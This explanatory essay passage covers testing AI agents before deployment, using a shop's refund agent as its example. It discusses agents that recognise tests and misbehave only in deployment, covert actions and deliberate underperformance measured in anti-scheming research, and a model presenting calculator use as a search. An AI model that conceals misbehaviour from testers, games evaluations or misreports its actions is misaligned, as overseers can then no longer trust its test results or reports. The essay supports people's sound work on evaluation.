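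The model also treats every test as a new draw. If an agent always behaves well on 90% of tasks and always badly on the rest, repeating one randomly chosen task 50 times has a 10% chance of revealing the bad behavior, while testing 50 different tasks has a 99.5% chance. So the shop has the same reason to prefer new tasks here as it does when measuring competence.

### When the agent can tell

Perfect disguise is a strong assumption, so Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that sees clues about whether a job is real. They prove that, with commitment, enough tests will expose almost every misaligned agent, provided that every clue has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. A misaligned agent gains from deployment only if it misbehaves after some clue. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the shop will eventually see the bad action.

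Catching an agent that behaves differently when tested can take a very long time. Suppose it misbehaves 10% of the time when a test looks real to it and never otherwise, and only one test in a hundred looks real. Each test then has a 0.1% chance of catching it. The agent would pass 50 tests 95% of the time, and the shop would need about 5,300 tests to bring that down to 0.5%. If only one test in a million looked real, the shop would need about 53 million.

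If none of them looks real, no number is enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent is misaligned once it has passed is

*π* × *q* / (*π* × *q* + 1 − *π*)

where *q* is the chance that a misaligned agent passes and an aligned agent always does. Suppose *π* is 10%. If *q* is 0.5%, passing reduces the probability to about 0.06%. But a misaligned agent that always recognises tests has a *q* of 1, and the probability stays at 10% after 50 tests or 50 million.

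An agent's motives matter much less when it can't tell tests from deployment. If the tasks are also the same, an agent that behaves well 97% of the time in tests will do so with customers, whatever its reasons.

Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet. The shop must be able to simulate it convincingly and judge the agent's actions in the simulation, and those actions must have real consequences only in deployment. A simple refund comes fairly close to meeting all three. A job involving months of planning may not, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable work may often be the hardest to simulate and judge.

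### Several kinds of job

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, turn this kind of game into problems that a computer can solve. In their simplest example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for the bad action in deployment and 1 for the good one. Before deploying it, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that fails a test gets nothing. If it behaves well with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

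(0.2 + 0.16*p* + 0.64*p*²) × (10 − 9*p*)

The first bracket is the agent's chance of being deployed after zero, one or two tests. The payoff is highest when *p* is about 0.55, so the agent behaves well only slightly more than half the time. But this agent would rather be deployed and behave well than be turned down, so if nine tests were certain to take place, its best strategy would be to behave well every time.

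Tewolde and colleagues also allow for several kinds of test and several jobs in deployment. A self-driving car might face city streets, motorways and bad weather. An agent may behave well in one kind of situation because it expects a better opportunity in another. A refund agent could handle every late parcel honestly and misbehave only with gift cards, which a test containing only late parcels would not reveal.

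Working out an agent's best strategy in such games is hard in general. A commercial solver couldn't finish simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points in the decision tree. A method called regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, took seven minutes to reach a strategy for a problem with about four million points. It isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy, but it did so for the problems in the main results where the solver had established the best strategy. A tester could use this method to estimate how a concealing agent would respond to a testing plan before running it. The experiments involved no real AI agents, so they can't show whether any agent behaves this way.

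### How often models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues directly measured how well models recognize tests. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people recognized tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chat.

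So the models were between the two extremes in the theory. But the score can't show whether screening would work, because that depends on whether at least some tests look entirely real. An agent could score 0.83 because it is unsure about most tests, or because it is certain about most and can't tell whether the rest are tests.

A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, looked for such a change. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Extra training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert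 actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

In one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model (a report on its testing). When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

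These results show that recognition can affect behaviour, but not whether the cause is a learned response or concealment. A count of remarks can also miss recognition that a model doesn't write down. All of these models date from 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

### Tests made from real work

If an agent can recognize a test because the customers are invented, the shop can test it on past conversations with real customers. OpenAI described this approach in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, and had a newer model write a replacement, so everything the model read before answering came from real use.

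With this method, models mentioned being in a test less often than they did with tests written by hand. The method also uncovered a fault the researchers had not been looking for, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

The shop could show the agent recorded conversations up to the point where an employee decided whether to give a refund, and have the agent make that decision. This avoids using a simulated customer, whose messages might reveal the test, but it tests only one step. An agent that checks the order in a simulated database may still find signs of a test there, such as an account with no other purchases.

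The shop could look for such signs by mixing a few hundred test transcripts with real ones and asking a capable model to sort them, as Needham and colleagues did. A score well above 0.5 would mean the test needs work, and the model's reasons might show where. A score near 0.5 would be encouraging, but the candidate might detect a sign the sorting model missed.

The shop could also send each new request to both an employee and the agent and record the agent's decision without acting on it. The opening message is then exactly what the agent would receive in deployment. As with replayed conversations, though, the comparison is reliable only for the agent's first step.

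## Choosing among many versions and deploying many copies

Once the shop has written its test tasks, it can try many versions of the refund agent by rewording the instructions, changing the model or adding a tool. Running each new version once on 100 tasks costs about $44. The shop can then use copies of the highest-scoring version to answer every customer. An employer hiring people can't test many candidates this cheaply or copy the best one. But the highest score usually overstates how well that version will perform, and any fault in it reaches every customer.

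### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the shop writes ten versions of the instructions, but the changes make no difference and every version succeeds on 70% of refund requests. The shop tests each version once, on a different set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. As with the best of ten job candidates, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 70 + 1.54 × 4.6, or 77%. The shop therefore expects the winning version to succeed on 77% of requests in deployment, but it succeeds on only 70%.

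Choosing the highest of the ten scores introduces an error even though none of the tests was biased, because a version can come first by being good or by being lucky. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The winner will probably perform worse than its score suggests, but it is still the shop's best choice if all the tests were equally thorough.

The disappointment grows with the number of versions. With 100 equally good versions instead of ten, the winner would score about 81%. The disappointment shrinks when the versions really differ, because a much better version can win without luck. Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation (2007) covers a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. If their true values are one standard error apart, the excess is 0.54, and the best option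 wins 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the excess is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the excess appear to shrink faster than it does.

A pass mark does not protect the shop when it tests many versions. An agent that succeeds on 93% of tasks has a 29% chance of reaching a pass mark of 95 out of 100. If the shop tests ten such versions, each on a separate set of tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

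### What reruns remove and what needs fresh tasks

The winner's extra 7 points come partly from lucky runs and partly from an easy set of tasks. On average, the two shares are proportional to the run-to-run variance *V*ᵣ and the between-task variance *V*ₜ, so if the variances are equal, each source accounts for 3.5 points. If the shop discards the winning score and runs the winner a thousand times on each of its 100 tasks, the new score will average 73.5%, because the reruns remove the luck but the tasks are still easier than usual. The average falls to 70% only when the winner is tested on fresh tasks.

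The shop could instead rerun every version many times before choosing. The scores would then differ only because some versions had easier tasks, but the highest of the ten scores would still average 75%. Giving all ten versions the same tasks works better, because an easy set then raises every version's score. The table shows the winner's average score when every version's true success rate is 70% and *V*ᵣ equals *V*ₜ.

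| How the shop tests the ten versions | 1 run per task | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own 100 tasks | 77.1% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| All on the same 100 tasks, correlation 0.9 | 75.2% | 72.2% | 71.6% |
| Winner retested on fresh tasks | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Even when the versions' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, each version suits some tasks slightly better than the others do, and the shop picks the version that happens to suit these 100 tasks.

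If the shop has no fresh tasks, it can adjust the score, which is what Smith and Winkler recommend. Their Bayesian method moves each estimate towards what the shop would have expected without the test. In its simplest form,

adjusted score = average of all versions + *R* × (score − average of all versions)

where *R* is the measurement reliability of the test. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog whose author had published a similar method, describes both as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a hierarchical analysis, the shop estimates the spread of true success rates from the scores themselves. Suppose the ten scores average 70% and have a variance of 30 squared points. Luck alone would produce about 21, which leaves 9 for real differences, so *R* is 9/30, or 0.3. A winner with 78% then has an adjusted score of 72.4%. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of *R*, so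 a retest on fresh tasks is safer where the shop can afford one.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of this problem in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 including those in a separate ranking for models that read images. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

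In the paper's own test, two copies of the same Cohere model, entered under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the highest score rose steadily with the number of variants, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

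LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread that determines the gain in their simulation. By its own calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by about 11 points, and the excess would disappear as new users voted. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores was noise.

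The operators are right about the simulation, and the 100-point figure deserves little weight. But noise alone can cause the optimizer's curse. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. The operators' figure of an 11-point overestimate for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which takes roughly five times as many votes. So the excess was probably between 10 and 25 points for a developer with dozens of variants, enough to pass several rivals in a crowded part of the ranking. Any further gain came from variants that voters actually preferred, and the operators see nothing wrong with helping developers find those.

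Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected that withdrawing scores also hides how well a company is doing at building useful models. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena (2026), as the company now calls itself, has kept that rule. New votes correct the excess as new tasks do, but only gradually if the site averages them with the old votes.

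### Held-out tasks

Before it starts testing, the shop can set some tasks aside for scoring the winning version. It might use 100 tasks to choose among its versions and keep another 100, called held-out tasks, that nobody runs until there is a winner. Because the held-out tasks played no part in the choice, the winner's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its success rate on the kind of task the shop writes, with a standard error of 4.6 points if that rate is 70%. Writing the held-out tasks costs $1,500, and running the winner on them costs $44.

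Held-out tasks become less reliable as they are reused. Suppose the shop revises the agent every month, runs the new version on the same held-out tasks and keeps whichever version has scored best so far. The held-out tasks are then an ordinary selection test. After ten months, if every version still succeeds on 70% of requests and difficulty is as similar as in the table, the best held-out score will average about 75%. The overestimate grows if someone reads the failures and adds an instruction to fix each one, because the score can then approach 100% without the agent getting better at anything else.

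Singh and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by training a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and testing it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests similar to those the site's users send. Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other kinds of task. LMArena replied that the result can't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge. But a shop that uses a fixed set of tasks and a model as the grader is in the situation the researchers tested.

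The shop can keep held-out tasks useful for longer by hiding them from the people who write the instructions and using them only on a version it is ready to deploy. Using new tasks for each version won't help if the shop keeps submitting versions until one passes. The agent that succeeds 93% of the time has a 29% chance of passing 100 fresh tasks at the 95% bar, and if the shop submits four slightly different versions of it, the chance that at least one passes is 75%. With 1,000 fresh tasks per version, the chance would be under 1% for one version and under 10% for ten. The shop should therefore record how many versions it has tried and use a longer final test when it has tried many.

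### A hundred people or a hundred copies

Suppose that, after all this care, each candidate the shop accepts still has a 10% chance of being bad, meaning that it has a serious fault the test missed. An employer who hires 100 people can expect 10 bad workers, and so can a shop that runs 100 copies of one agent.

If people turn out bad independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of bad workers is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. With copies, either all 100 are good, with a probability of 90%, or all 100 are bad, with a probability of 10%. The average squared distance from the mean of 10 is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30.

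The employer has less than a 0.1% chance of getting more than 20 bad workers, but is almost certain to get at least one. The shop has a 10% chance of getting 100 and a 90% chance of getting none.

The copies share the same success probability on each kind of request, but they don't all fail at the same moment. Each has its own lucky and unlucky runs, and those still average out over many customers. Human hires aren't fully independent either, because the same supervisor chose them all with the same test. A correlation of 0.05 between any two hires would raise their standard deviation from 3 to about 7.

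### What a cautious employer should pay for tests

An employer who cares only about the average result would treat the two cases alike. A risk-averse one will pay something to avoid uncertainty. A common approximation in economics adds a charge for risk to the average loss, equal to the variance of the loss divided by 2*τ*, where *τ* is the employer's risk tolerance in money. A more cautious employer has a lower *τ*. If each of *n* workers has a probability *π* of being bad and a bad worker costs *ℓ*, the totals are

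people: *nℓπ* + *nℓ*²*π*(1 − *π*)/2*τ*

copies: *nℓπ* + *n*²*ℓ*²*π*(1 − *π*)/2*τ*

The formulas differ only in that the one for copies contains *n*². Doubling the number of copies therefore doubles the average loss but quadruples the penalty for risk.

The table uses illustrative values of $1,000 for a bad worker and $50,000 for risk tolerance.

| | 100 people | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss when *π* is 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
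| Charge for risk | $90 | $9,000 |
| Total when *π* is 10% | $10,090 | $19,000 |
| Total when *π* is 1% | $1,010 | $1,990 |
| Most it is worth paying to lower *π* from 10% to 1% | $9,080 | $17,010 |

The employer has to spread $9,080 over 100 tests, or about $91 a person, while the shop can spend all $17,010 on testing one agent. Most of this difference comes from scale, since an employer with no aversion to risk would still pay $90 to test each person and $9,000 to test the agent. Risk aversion adds almost nothing to the budget for people but nearly doubles the budget for copies. The approximation understates the cost of a rare, large loss, so the shop's true figure is probably above $17,010.

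This is a reason to buy better tests, but more runs are worth the money only while they lower *π*. Suppose half of the bad agents have a fault that none of the test tasks triggers. An agent that passes still has about a 5% chance of being bad, and the standard deviation of the number of bad copies is still 22, however often the shop runs the test. Once more runs stop lowering *π*, the money is better spent on new kinds of task or a trial with real requests.

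### Whether different models fail differently

The shop could also divide the work among several agents built on different models. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how closely their faults are related. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of bad workers out of 100 when each agent does an equal share of the work and has a 10% chance of being bad.

| Number of different agents | Independent faults | Correlation of 0.5 |
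|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 26 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 22 |
| 100 | 3 | 21 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a second agent helps a little and the next 98 hardly matter.

Software engineers have argued about such correlations since the late 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote. The method was expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on its history, reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

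Eckhardt and Lee worked out when such programs fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = (average *θ*)² + Var(*θ*)

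which is the identity behind pass^2, with failures in place of successes. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programmers who never speak to each other will still write programs that tend to fail together, because they find the same inputs difficult.

Suppose that half of all possible refund agents mishandle a request with a lost receipt, 2% mishandle any other request, and a tenth of requests involve a lost receipt. The average failure rate is 6.8%. If failures were independent, two agents would both fail on 0.5% of requests, but they both fail on 2.5%.

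The same applies to votes among larger groups. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate. On an input that most programmers' versions get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

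Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That was about ten times as many shared failures as their individual failure rates would predict if they were independent.

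About half of the faults affected more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can test whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. The researchers warned that the result came from one small problem, and that the method can still be useful but is less reliable than independence would predict.

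Language models have more in common than those students did, because their training is so similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public set of results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to find several strong agents with different weaknesses.

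Part of the measured agreement on errors may be an artefact. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on an error, and accurate models will do that more often. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, which makes agreement more likely. But the thirteen agents that Peng and colleagues tested on factory data also tended to make the same forbidden calculation.

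Shared errors also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. If a shop's agent and grader come from the same developer, the agent's score may therefore be too high.

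Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that very reliable software fails too rarely for any feasible experiment to justify assuming that versions fail independently. Refund agents fail often enough for the shop to measure how often they fail together. If the shop runs both agents from the lost-receipt example on the same 1,000 tasks, both should fail on about 25 of them, compared with about five if their failures were independent.

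Two agents with related faults can still usefully check each other. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The shop could have both agents decide each refund and send disagreements to a person. In the same example, this would catch at least 63% of an agent's mistakes, compared with 93% if the two agents failed independently.

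### When every firm accepts the same agent

If many shops choose the same agent, its faults spread further than any one shop considered when choosing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that shared judgement can do harm even without a serious fault. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from the same vendor. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither bought.

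This happens because the firm that hires second gets only the vendor's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates independently, it might have spotted someone the vendor had wrongly placed lower down. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a related model and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Their loss doesn't apply to firms choosing AI agents, because it depends on each candidate being able to take only one job, and two shops can both run the best agent. The loss matters more when agents make decisions about people. In a simulation with real CVs, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those people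 were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% reflects both sound judgement and errors the models share.

### Correcting a fault in every copy

Faults in copies can be easier to fix than faults in human hires, which partly offsets these drawbacks. An employer with ten bad hires has to find each one and retrain or replace them individually, but a shop with 100 bad copies has only one fault to find, and one change to the instructions may correct it in every copy.

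The comparison then depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose it takes 26 weeks to discover and replace a bad employee, and one week to discover and correct a bad agent. A hundred people then produce an average of 260 weeks of bad work, with a standard deviation of 78. A hundred copies produce an average of 10 weeks, with a standard deviation of 30. The copies have the smaller standard deviation as long as discovering and correcting a bad agent takes less than a tenth of the time it takes to discover and replace a bad employee.

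Discovering a fault is the difficult part. If 100 copies each handle 50 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will occur five times a day. The shop would know within a day or two if every case produced a complaint, but a customer who receives too much money won't complain. A supervisor who reads 50 random conversations a week will find the fault only about once in 20 weeks, and by then the agent will have made the same mistake about 700 times. Correcting the instructions won't recover the refunds already paid.

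The shop may also be unable to correct a fault in the model's weights, because only the provider can change them and a new instruction may not be enough. A correction can cause new errors, and it reaches every copy as quickly as the old fault did. The shop can limit the damage by correcting five copies first and keeping the previous version ready.

If the shop runs several different agents, repairing them all with the same tests may make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging separately written programs makes each one more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. Knight and Leveson gave each of their 27 programs a different set of 200 acceptance tests because a single set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. A shop with two agents could likewise keep separate repair tasks for each, but it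 would have to pay someone to write both sets.
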